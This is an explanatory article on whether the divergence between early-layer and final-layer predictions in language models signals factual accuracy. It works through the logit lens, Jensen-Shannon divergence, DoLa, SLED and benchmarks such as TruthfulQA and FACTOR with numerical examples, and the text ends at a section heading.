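# Divergence between early-layer and final-layer predictions as a signal of factual accuracy in language models

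## What is an early-layer prediction, and how is its distance from the final one measured?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it passes the text through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Only the last layer's result counts as the output, but a researcher can read out a provisional prediction from any earlier layer and compare it with the final one. The gap between the two is the layer divergence. Interest in it grew with *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used the differences between layers to make Meta's LLaMA models more accurate. If those differences help a model get its facts right, the size of the gap may show which words are true and which the model has made up.

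### From token to probability

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Washington State. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table. In the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, each vector has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

The vectors then go through the layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward step, which works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, an arrangement that engineers call a residual connection. The vector at a given position, its hidden state, is therefore a running total. Writing h₀ for the starting vector and uⱼ for everything layer j adds:

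hⱼ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uⱼ

After the last layer, n, a linear map called the output head (φ below) turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score z for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

Q(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(w)), summing over every token w

Q is the final-layer prediction, the distribution that the model normally outputs.

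Because the layers only ever add to the hidden state, the vector after layer 16 has the same length as the vector after layer 32, and usually much the same coordinate system. So the output head fits it too. Applying the head there gives the early-layer prediction:

Pⱼ = softmax(φ(hⱼ))

Course notes from the research group Bau Lab spell out the algebra. The output head is linear, so the final logits are a sum of separate contributions from all the attention and feedforward steps. It follows that final logits minus early logits equals whatever the layers in between contributed. (Models also rescale the hidden state just before the output head. That breaks the exact equality, but it does little harm to the intuition.)

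An early-layer prediction is not guaranteed to make sense, because ordinary training scores only the final output. In principle, a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer and still compute exactly the same answers, but produce gibberish when read early. Real models mostly don't produce gibberish, though reading them this way introduces distortions.

Engineers first used intermediate predictions to save time. In "early exit", which Chuang and colleagues trace to work from 2016 onwards, the model stops computing once an intermediate prediction looks good enough. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's own output head to its intermediate layers to study the model, and named the technique the "logit lens". The early guesses tended to be nonsense, later ones were words of the right general kind, and well before the last layer they were close to the final prediction.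 In one exception, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" only in its very last layers, even though the word was already in the prompt.

### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Comparing two predictions takes a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The standard starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

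KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For each token, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the log of the ratio of the token's probability under P to its probability under Q, then averages these logs using P as the weights. The result is zero when the distributions match. The measure is awkward for comparing layers because swapping P and Q can change the result, and because the value grows without limit as Q's probability for a token that is likely under P approaches zero.

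The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) fixes both by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

One way to picture the result is with a coin. Someone flips it in secret, draws a token from the early prediction on heads or from the final prediction on tails, and announces only the token. The JSD is the average amount of information the token gives about the coin. If the two predictions are identical it gives none, and the JSD is 0. If they have no tokens in common, it gives the coin away completely, and the JSD reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With logarithms in base 2 the unit is the bit and the maximum is 1.)

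The calculation here uses the Washington example with which Chuang and colleagues illustrate their method. The probabilities are invented, and "other" combines the rest of the vocabulary.

| Token | Early-layer prediction | Final-layer prediction | Midpoint | Contribution to JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0023 |
| Olympia | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0482 |
| other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0262 |

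The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.082 for the early prediction and 0.071 for the final one. Their average, the JSD, is about 0.077 nats, or 11% of the maximum. The KL divergence between the two predictions themselves is 0.300 in one direction and 0.353 in the other.

Most of the divergence comes from Olympia, whose probability quadrupled. But Seattle still leads, so a model that always takes its most probable token would answer "Seattle" and be wrong. If Seattle really were the capital, that answer would be right, but the JSD would still be 0.077. It would also be 0.077 if the two predictions changed places, so that the later layers pushed the model away from Olympia. The formula doesn't depend on which token is true. If divergence does track truth, it must be because of some regularity in how models compute, and the only way to find that regularity is to check divergences against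 answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

The JSD also can't be used to choose between "Seattle" and "Olympia", because it compares two whole distributions and so has one value per position in the text, which both candidates share. That value might still serve as a warning of a possible error at that position.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Chuang and colleagues observed that in LLaMA-7B, divergence stayed high into the upper layers at names and dates, which require factual knowledge, and fell earlier at function words and at words copied from the question. The "plasma" case shows that a model can also settle late on a word it only has to copy. Even if divergence matched factual content perfectly, it would only show where a factual error could happen, because it would be high both when a model recalls the right year and when it invents one.

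Divergence can mark wrong tokens only if it differs between true and false names, or between true and false dates. Researchers disagree on which direction to expect. Chuang and colleagues interpret late change as a sign that the upper layers may be adding factual knowledge. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that a model's middle layers agree with each other when it recalls a fact successfully, and that disagreement signals a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false.

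They use cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) rather than the JSD. They average the hidden states over a short span of text, then measure the distance either between neighbouring layers in the middle third of the model or between each of those layers and the last layer. Their decoder generates several candidate spans and subtracts a penalty for disagreement from each span's log-probability. With one version of this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 12.39 percentage points over ordinary decoding on a combined score for truthful and informative answers. Chuang and colleagues also reported more truthful answers with their method. The two measures differ enough that both hypotheses could be partly right, but we can't tell from an improved decoder what changes between layers mean.

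Layer-contrastive decoding could raise accuracy even if the size of the JSD carried no information about truth. It chooses the next token from the difference between final-layer and early-layer predictions, which shows how much each candidate gained or lost. In the example, Olympia went up fourfold and Seattle fell by a sixth, which is much more informative than the JSD of 0.077 alone. DoLa uses the JSD only to pick which early layer to compare with the final one. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) chose that layer from the model's attention patterns instead. On each of the six main models it tested, most of the benchmark scores still beat ordinary decoding.

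### AUROC: how well a score picks out errors

The usual measure of how well divergence detects wrong tokens is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong item a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *Semantic Volume* (2025) defines it this way for hallucinated and correct answers. Some papers reverse the direction, such as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), which counts how often the correct answer scores higher. A detector with an AUROC of 0.3 is also informative, because reversing its scores gives 0.7.

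In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked models the same question several times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. This measure had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for a simpler measure that ignored meaning and used only the probabilities of the word sequences. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, a score built from the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, reached 0.693 on science exam questions, compared with 0.578 for the log-probability of the answer. At an AUROC of about 0.69, the scores for right and wrong answers overlap heavily.

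Statistical significance is a much weaker standard. Subbalakshmi and colleagues report p-values between 3.46 × 10⁻²⁶ and 7.87 × 10⁻¹⁴ for separating hallucinated from non-hallucinated text. The separation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure how often the detector ranks an error above a correct answer. The tested scores also include the text's ordinary log-probability, so they don't isolate the disagreement between layers.

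The choice of tokens to compare also matters, because a detector can score well just by finding where facts occur, even if it can't distinguish true ones from false ones. Suppose a model generates 1,000 tokens. Of these, 800 are function words, all correct and with low divergence. The other 200 are names and dates with high divergence, and 50 of them are fabricated, meaning that they carry a false factual claim. If divergence is unrelated to truth among the names and dates, each fabricated token still has higher divergence than all 800 function words and, on average, half of the 150 correct names and dates. The AUROC is therefore 875/950, or 0.92. It drops to 0.5 when only names and dates are compared.

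### TruthfulQA

Papers in this literature mostly use two benchmarks to test whether a decoding method raises accuracy. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 deliberately adversarial questions in 38 categories. They are designed to draw out what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. One question asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

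In the open-ended version, the model writes its own answer. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and a model could score 100% by declining every question. Answers therefore get a separate score for informativeness, and many papers report the two combined. In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of questions and a human participant on 94%, but these figures are now out of date. Lin and colleagues relied on human judges and offered a fine-tuned GPT-3 as a cheaper substitute, but that model is no longer supported, as *PruneCD* (2025) points out. *PruneCD* uses fine-tuned Llama-2 models instead, while Subbalakshmi and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gap of a few points between two papers' open-ended scores may therefore be due to the different judges.

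The multiple-choice version involves no writing. The model assigns a likelihood to each reference answer separately, and three scores summarise the result:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the designated best answer gets a higher likelihood than every false answer.
- MC2 is the total likelihood of the true answers divided by the total for all answers, true and false.
- MC3, as *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) describes it, is the average share of true answers that get a higher likelihood than the false ones.

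Suppose a question has two true answers with relative likelihoods of 2 (the designated best) and 5, and two false ones with 3 and 2. MC1 is 0, because the best answer is less likely than one of the false ones. MC2 is 7/12, or 0.58. MC3 is 0.5. Definitions vary between papers. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* describes MC2 as the percentage of questions on which the true answers have a higher total likelihood than the false ones, and by that definition this question would get full marks.

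MC1 and MC3 depend only on the order of the answers, but MC2 also depends on how far apart their likelihoods are. Squaring all four likelihoods in the example raises MC2 to 0.69 without changing the order. A decoding method that spreads probabilities apart or pulls them together can therefore change MC2 even if the ranking stays the same. Chuang and colleagues point out a different weakness in MC1, which is more sensitive to fluctuations because it is winner-takes-all.

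TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a version that pairs one true answer with one similar false answer, and they recommend using it from now on. They think past results are probably still valid. They worry that a model that sees all the options at once can spot the odd one out among several paraphrases. Papers on layer-contrastive decoding normally score each answer separately, which prevents that particular shortcut.

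A bigger problem here is that success on TruthfulQA may not carry over to other kinds of factual error. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors, where a model gives different answers on different tries, from consistent errors, which it learned from its training data. TruthfulQA is built around consistent errors, in particular popular misconceptions. An invented date in a biography is more likely to be arbitrary.

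### FACTOR

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduces FACTOR, a benchmark that comes closer to testing for invented names and dates. Each item is a passage from a real document followed by four versions of the next sentence, the original and three false ones, so guessing scores 25%. The model gets the item right if it gives the original the highest average log-probability per token. FACTOR has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news articles and 236 from expert question-and-answer texts.

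InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the false versions. One passage is about Donne, who became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. The false versions move the date to 1987, give him a different post, have him decline the job, change his sex, or put the appointment before the end of his previous term instead of after it. Automatic filters then removed any version that didn't contradict the original or that read much less fluently. In a sample checked by hand, about 98% of the versions were false. The Wikipedia versions differed from the original by an average of only 2.3 edits.

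Such small edits make style a poor guide to the answer, and the test was hard for the models of the time. The best score on the Wikipedia items was 58.0%, from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. But in FACTOR, as in multiple-choice TruthfulQA, a model only ranks sentences that already exist. A higher score means that the true sentence became relatively more likely, which doesn't by itself show that the model will invent fewer facts when it writes freely. Muhlgay and colleagues tested that link with human annotation of 1,200 generated completions and found that FACTOR accuracy predicted factual accuracy in open-ended text. Their evidence concerns ordinary models, though, and doesn't establish that the link holds when a decoding method alters the probabilities.

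## What did the DoLa authors observe, and how does their method use it?

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) is based on a pattern that Chuang and colleagues noticed in LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the models Meta released in early 2023. LLaMA-7B is now several generations old, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in newer models.

### One question about the Nobel Prize

Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The model answered Wole Soyinka, in 1986. For each token of the answer, they computed the JSD between the final-layer prediction and the early-layer predictions at layers 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 30. (LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and layer 0 means the token's vector before any layer has added to it.)

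The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between early-layer and final-layer predictions was still extremely high in the upper layers at "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". It became very small from the middle layers onwards at function words such as "was" and "the", and at phrases the model could copy from the question, such as "Nobel Prize". Chuang and colleagues took this to mean that the model's predictions for easy tokens change little after the middle layers, while it may still be adding factual knowledge in the upper layers for names and dates.

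Soyinka did win the prize in 1986, so the high divergence here occurs on a correct name and date. Treating it as a sign of fabrication would have wrongly flagged both. The answer contains no invented name or date for comparison.

### The test on news text

Because one sentence is only anecdotal evidence, Chuang and colleagues added a larger test in an appendix. They used 3,250 examples from the validation set of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators have marked the names of people, places, organisations and a few other things. A token that is part of one of these names is an entity token.

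LLaMA-7B didn't write any of this text. At each position the model predicted the next token, and then received the real next token whatever it had predicted, a procedure called teacher forcing. Chuang and colleagues recorded which of the even-numbered layers had the highest JSD from the final layer. Here are their results, with the layers after 0 added up into two groups:

| Layer with the highest JSD | Entity tokens | Non-entity tokens |
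|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.56% | 75.55% |
| 2 to 18 | 5.13% | 2.37% |
| 20 to 30 | 59.30% | 22.11% |

We would expect divergence to peak at layer 0 if the prediction started far from its final form and moved steadily towards it. A peak near the top is more surprising. At 25.40% of entity tokens and 12.98% of non-entity tokens, the most divergent layer was layer 30. At these tokens, the prediction just before the end was further from the final one than it had been at layer 0, where the model had not yet used any context.

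The difference between the two columns is real, but the layer where divergence peaks is only loosely related to whether a token belongs to a name. Using a peak in layers 20 to 30 as a yes-or-no detector of names gives an AUROC of about 0.69. If one token in six belonged to a name, only about 35% of the tokens it flagged would be names. The test also records only where the divergence peaks, so a token whose JSD stays high across the layers but is slightly higher at layer 0 counts as a layer-0 token. CoNLL-2003 doesn't mark dates as entities, so the test didn't cover the half of the original observation about dates such as "1986".

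Chuang and colleagues call the study preliminary. They note that because LLaMA didn't write the sentences, it may predict a name where the text has an ordinary word, or the reverse, which adds noise. They say that labelling tokens by hand in the model's own output would be more accurate but more expensive.

The test's main limitation as evidence about factual accuracy is that it compares entity tokens with non-entity tokens rather than correct tokens with incorrect ones. Human journalists wrote the text, so it contained no fabricated tokens. The JSD at each position depends only on the preceding text and the model's predictions, so when the next real token is a name, LLaMA may have been about to produce that name or a wrong one, and the table pools both cases. The appendix doesn't split the entity column by whether LLaMA's top prediction matched the real name, which would have been a first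 test of whether divergence correlates with factual accuracy.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in four open models, including Llama-3-8B. They read the early layers with a "tuned lens", which applies a small trained correction to each layer's hidden state before the output head. They measured the earliest layer at which the model's final predicted token ranks first, rather than the JSD.

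In the language models Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, determiners such as "the" became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. For factual prompts, such as asking where the Statue of Liberty is, one-token answers became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. The first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both models.

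So the contrast between function words and facts holds up, but its connection with factual knowledge looks weaker, because ordinary nouns and verbs took about as many layers to predict as one-token facts. Gupta and colleagues give the example of "day" after "Today is a sunny", which takes a grasp of English but hardly any knowledge of the world.

Word frequency may also explain part of the pattern. In Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% in the final layer. If the early layers mostly predict words like "the", they will match the final layer whenever the right word is "the", even if the later layers add no facts.

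Gupta and colleagues also found that the tokens of a single answer can reach the top rank at very different layers. In Pythia, the first token of a three-token fact did so at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The rest of a name is easy to predict once the model has produced the start. If the JSD behaves in the same way, it will vary considerably between the tokens of a name, even though the whole name is either right or wrong. These results, like the Soyinka example, come from correct answers.

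### Why contrast the layers?

DoLa is based on the idea that lower layers mostly handle grammar and higher layers add factual knowledge, so amplifying the changes made in the higher layers should make factually correct words more likely. Chuang and colleagues support this with earlier research, including a finding that the "knowledge neurons" of BERT, an older Google model, are in its topmost layers. In their Washington example, "Seattle" is probable at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence, while "Olympia" becomes more probable as the higher layers add the fact.

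*PruneCD* disputes two assumptions in this reasoning, that facts enter in the higher layers and that the JSD identifies where they enter. Against the first, it cites research in which the upper layers amplify probabilities that earlier layers have already shaped. Gupta and colleagues, also drawing on earlier work, place stored facts in the middle layers. If so, Olympia's probability would rise late because the model was amplifying a fact it had already retrieved. DoLa could still help, because it favors tokens whose probability rises late, whatever the cause, but a large late change would no longer show that the model was retrieving a fact.

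### The algorithm

The user chooses a candidate set of early layers before generating any text. Chuang and colleagues divided LLaMA-7B into lower and upper halves, and larger models into as many as four groups. They kept only the even-numbered layers to save time, tried each group on validation data, and used the best one. Their code page lists the lower half of LLaMA-7B as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 32, where 32 is the final layer.

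As before, Q is the final-layer prediction and Pⱼ is the prediction at layer j. For each new token, DoLa then does the following:

1. It runs the model once, and applies the output head to the final hidden state and to the hidden state of every candidate layer.
2. It computes the JSD between Q and each Pⱼ. The layer with the highest value becomes the contrast layer, m.
3. It discards every token x that fails the plausibility constraint, Q(x) ≥ α · max Q, where max Q is the probability of the most likely token and α is 0.1.
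4. It gives each remaining token the score F(x) = ln( Q(x) / Pₘ(x) ).
5. It lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared (the repetition penalty), applies softmax and chooses a token.

The rest of the Washington example uses only the log ratio in step 4 and the softmax in step 5. For now, "other" counts as a single token.

| Token | Early-layer prediction | Final-layer prediction | Ratio | Log ratio | Probability under DoLa |
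|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.833 | −0.182 | 0.16 |
| Olympia | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.77 |
| other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | −1.099 | 0.06 |

Softmax turns the log ratios back into plain ratios and divides each by their sum, 5.167. Olympia gets a probability of 0.77 and overtakes Seattle, so a model that always picks the most probable token now gives the right answer.

In a real vocabulary, "other" would be thousands of separate tokens. The most probable token has a probability of 0.5, so the plausibility constraint removes any token below 0.05. If none of the other tokens reached that level, the constraint would remove them all, leaving Olympia with 0.83 and Seattle with 0.17.

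### What the JSD contributes

The JSD of 0.077 nats is not in this table because it served only to select the layer whose probabilities are in the first column.

Suppose a second candidate layer gives Seattle and Olympia 0.45 each and "other" 0.1. Its JSD from the final prediction is only about 0.001, so DoLa uses the first layer instead. If DoLa had used the second, Seattle's ratio would have been 1.11 and Olympia's 0.89, and Seattle would have stayed ahead. The choice of layer can therefore change the answer, but once DoLa has chosen a layer, it reranks the answers using only the log ratios.

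Swapping the early and final predictions leaves the JSD unchanged, but DoLa now pushes the model towards the wrong city. Seattle rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while Olympia falls from 0.4 to 0.1, giving ratios of 1.2 and 0.25. If the constraint again removes the other tokens, Seattle gets 0.83 and Olympia 0.17.

The company Hugging Face, whose code library many researchers use to run open models, provides an implementation of DoLa that also uses the divergence only to choose among candidate layers. When there is only one candidate, the code skips the divergence calculation and goes straight to the subtraction. Chuang and colleagues call this version DoLa-static and tested it as an alternative.

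The code also differs from the textbook calculation in ways that matter to anyone who reuses it to measure divergence. It computes the two KL terms backwards, from the midpoint to each prediction instead of from each prediction to the midpoint, which gives 0.087 instead of 0.077 in the Washington example. The reversed version has no upper limit, and it can rank the layers differently if one of them gives almost no probability to a token to which the final layer gives a high probability. The code then averages over the vocabulary instead of summing, which makes the numbers tiny but doesn't affect the choice of layer. It also applies the output head to the early hidden states without the usual rescaling. When it processes several texts at once, it averages their divergences and uses one contrast layer for all of them, so the choice is not always specific to a token.

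### Does the highest JSD find the right layer?

Chuang and colleagues wanted a contrast layer whose prediction is plausible but less factual. They chose the layer with the highest JSD because a large difference means the model's output changes a lot after that layer, so the later layers may add more knowledge.

However, the JSD at a layer compares that layer's prediction with the final one, so it doesn't show where between them the prediction changed. For example, the JSD might be 0.40 at layer 16, fall slowly to 0.37 at layer 24, and then drop to 0.05 at layer 26. The model changed its prediction between layers 24 and 26, but DoLa would choose layer 16. Looking for the largest drop in JSD between neighbouring layers would locate the change.

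In practice, the rule often chooses the lowest layer available. Sakai and colleagues found that when the candidates were the upper half of LLaMA-7B's layers, DoLa chose the lowest, layer 16, in more than 80% of cases on TruthfulQA. *PruneCD* likewise reports that DoLa often chose the lowest candidate layer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both findings cast some doubt on the idea that the method adapts to the difficulty of each token. Subtracting a low layer's predictions can still be useful, though, because the comparison includes every change made above that layer.

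The rule can also select a layer that is useless for contrast. Suppose an early layer gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so contrasting with this layer has no effect on a decoder that takes the top token. Yet if the final layer is confident, the JSD between the two will be close to its maximum. The rule would then select this layer over one that predicts a plausible wrong answer, which is the kind DoLa needs. *PruneCD* found nearly flat early predictions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

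### Contrastive decoding between two models

The subtraction and the plausibility constraint both come from an earlier method, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, designed for a different problem. When a language model always looks for the most probable text, it tends to produce something short and repetitive. When it samples at random, it tends to drift off topic. Small models have these faults more severely than large ones, so Li and colleagues compared a large "expert" with a small "amateur" and favoured the tokens that the expert found much more likely:

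score(x) = ln p_expert(x) − ln p_amateur(x)

In their main experiments, the expert was OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and the amateur was OPT-125M, about a hundredth the size. Neither needed further training. People who compared the results for coherence preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling, a standard method, 2.6 times as often as the reverse. Li and colleagues were aiming for fluent and coherent writing. They mentioned that a larger model may have learned facts that a smaller one hasn't, but they didn't measure factual accuracy.

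DoLa keeps the formula but replaces the amateur with an early layer of the same model, so there is no need to find and run a suitable second model. The layer used as the amateur can also change from one token to the next.

An early layer may be less useful for comparison than a small language model. A small model is trained to predict the next token, so its mistakes are usually plausible ones for a language model. An early layer has only learned to pass useful information to the layers above, so its prediction may not mean much. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they tried very weak amateurs. A larger size gap between expert and amateur generally helped, but n-gram models, which predict only from short word sequences, made so many errors that comparing against them no longer revealed the expert's failings, and the text got worse.

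Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, also contrasted higher and lower layers within one model, and called their method autocontrastive decoding. According to Chuang and colleagues, the method was aimed at diversity and coherence in small GPT-2 models, used specially trained output heads for the early layers, and increased hallucinations. Chuang and colleagues suspected that model size explained the difference in results. When they applied DoLa to GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, the model's factuality scores fell too. They think a small model hasn't learned enough facts for its layers to differ in a useful way. If they are right, a large change between layers is not evidence of factual knowledge in every model.

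### What the plausibility constraint prevents

Log ratios are unreliable when the probabilities are tiny. Li and colleagues give the example of the token "NetMessage", which made no sense in its context. The expert gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are practically zero, but the expert's is tens of thousands of times higher, so the token scored 10.6, far above any sensible continuation. They call this a false positive. The constraint removes such tokens before scoring because their final probability is far below a tenth of the most likely token's.

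The opposite problem, a false negative, occurs when a token is so easy that both models get it right. The tokeniser they used splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both expert and amateur gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was only 0.0006, lower than that of some bad continuations. The constraint eliminates every other token, because none can reach a tenth of 0.99, so "orn" is chosen whatever its score.

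With α at 0.1, the leading token is the only one that qualifies whenever its probability is above about 0.91, because the remaining probability is too small for any other token to reach the threshold. DoLa can't change the model's top choice at such a position, even if that choice is wrong and the layer divergence is high.

Below that level, the constraint can still let DoLa replace a correct token with a wrong one. Suppose a correct name has a probability of 0.6 in both the early and the final prediction, while a wrong name rises from 0.02 to 0.1. The wrong name passes the threshold of 0.06. Its ratio is 5, compared with 1 for the correct name, so DoLa chooses it, even though the correct name is six times as likely in the final prediction. Whether the method does more good than harm depends on how often tokens that rise in the late layers are true, which has to be measured on benchmarks.

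### Repetition and running time

Chuang and colleagues worried that reducing the influence of the lower layers might damage grammar. They found no such damage, but DoLa did sometimes repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of step-by-step reasoning. This is odd because DoLa builds on a method that was meant to reduce repetition. One possible reason is that the earlier method subtracts the predictions of a small model, and small models are unusually repetitive, whereas early layers may not be.

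DoLa uses a repetition penalty of 1.2 to discourage repeated tokens. In the usual implementation, a token that has already appeared has its score divided by 1.2 if the score is positive and multiplied by 1.2 if it is negative. If "Olympia" had already appeared, its log ratio would fall from 1.386 to 1.155, lowering its ratio from 4 to about 3.2. On two reasoning benchmarks, the penalty improved DoLa's results but made ordinary decoding worse. Hugging Face's code warns users who set the penalty below 1.2.

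DoLa needs only one run of the model per token, plus an extra use of the output head for each candidate layer. Chuang and colleagues found that decoding took 1.01 to 1.08 times as long as usual. LLaMA-7B went from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds per token, and the 65-billion-parameter version from 321.6 to 324.9. Others have measured larger slowdowns. Sakai and colleagues found that decoding took 1.24 times as long on LLaMA-7B, and in *PruneCD*'s test the speed fell from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens per second, or about 1.16 times as long per token. Even with the largest of these slowdowns, DoLa needs much less computation than semantic entropy, which requires generating several answers to every question.

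## How do SLED and related methods use all the layers instead of one?

DoLa picks one early layer according to the JSD between its prediction and the final layer's. SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) uses every early layer, and replaces JSD with the direction in which the logits move between each early layer and the last. Zhang, Juan and colleagues, at Duke University and Google, presented the method at NeurIPS 2024. They report better benchmark scores than DoLa's and argue that choosing a layer by JSD works less well when there are more layers to choose from. They later revised the paper to include newer models, such as Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and gpt-oss.

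### The idea behind SLED

Training reduces a model's error by adjusting it in small steps. The gradient of the error is the direction that would increase it fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. Suppose the true next token is i, and let eᵢ be the distribution that gives token i a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The error of layer j's prediction is the KL divergence KL(eᵢ ‖ Pⱼ), and its gradient with respect to the layer's logits is:

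gradient = (Pⱼ − eᵢ) / τ

Here τ is the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax and is often 1. A step against this gradient raises the true token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability.

Nobody can compute this gradient while the model is answering a question, because the true token is unknown. Zhang and colleagues instead work backwards from the change in logits between the early and final layers. They assume that the final logits are better, so this change should resemble a training step. For each plausible token, they measure how closely the change matches the step that training would take if that token were the true one.

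With z for the final logits, zⱼ for the logits at layer j and Q for the final-layer prediction, SLED does the following for each new token:

1. It runs the model once, applies the output head at every layer, and keeps the k tokens with the highest final logits. Zhang and colleagues tested values of k from 5 to 50.
2. For each early layer, it computes the difference zⱼ − z.
3. For each of the k tokens, it computes the cosine similarity between this difference and Pⱼ − eᵢ. It sets negative values to zero and squares the rest.
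4. It adds up each token's squares over all the early layers and divides by the total for all k tokens. The result, m, is a probability distribution that serves as an estimate of the model's "latent knowledge".
5. It moves the final logits one step towards m, and gives every token outside the top k a very low logit, such as −1,000:

new z(i) = z(i) − (α/τ) · (Q(i) − m(i))

In this formula, α is the step size and is unrelated to the α in DoLa's plausibility constraint. The squaring in step 3 widens the gap between good and poor matches. (The algorithm listing in an earlier version of the paper omits the squaring.) Because the squares go into a single total, a layer whose difference closely matches some token's gradient has more influence on m than a layer that matches none.

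### A worked update

In the Washington example, the early-layer prediction was 0.6 for Seattle, 0.1 for Olympia and 0.3 for "other", and the final one was 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Taking the logarithms of these probabilities as logits, steps 2 to 4 give the following for this one layer:

| Token | Early logit minus final logit | Cosine similarity | Squared, with negatives set to zero | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
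| Seattle | 0.182 | 0.130 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| Olympia | −1.386 | 0.845 | 0.714 | 0.98 |
| other | 1.099 | −0.484 | 0 | 0 |

The differences are DoLa's log ratios with the signs reversed. They closely resemble a training step towards Olympia, so Olympia gets nearly the whole share. Without squaring, Olympia would get 0.87 and Seattle 0.13.

Other layers may point elsewhere, so assume that m comes to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 once SLED has combined them all. With α and τ both equal to 1, step 5 gives:

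| Token | Final probability Q | Estimate m | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.37 |
| Olympia | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.53 |
| other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Lowering a logit by 0.3 multiplies the probability by 0.741, and raising it by 0.3 multiplies the probability by 1.350. Dividing the resulting values by their total, 1.010, gives the last column.

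Olympia overtakes Seattle, as it did under DoLa, but by a smaller margin. DoLa replaces the final distribution with the log ratios, while SLED only adjusts it. Since Q − m always lies between −1 and 1, no logit among the top k can move by more than 1 at this step size, so SLED can't displace a leading token whose probability is above about 0.84. Larger steps raise that limit. Zhang and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.01 to 10 and found that SLED worked well except at extremes such as 10. Smaller steps worked better for larger models and chat models.

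SLED adjusts the final logits instead of replacing them with m because m is only an estimate. An earlier version of the SLED paper reports a test that used m itself as the output. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, this lowered the MC1 score on TruthfulQA to 25.2, compared with 35.6 for ordinary decoding, but raised accuracy on FACTOR from 56.8% to 63.6%. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat also did worse on TruthfulQA and better on FACTOR. So m contains some useful information, but it can be less accurate than the prediction it is supposed to correct.

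### Direction instead of size

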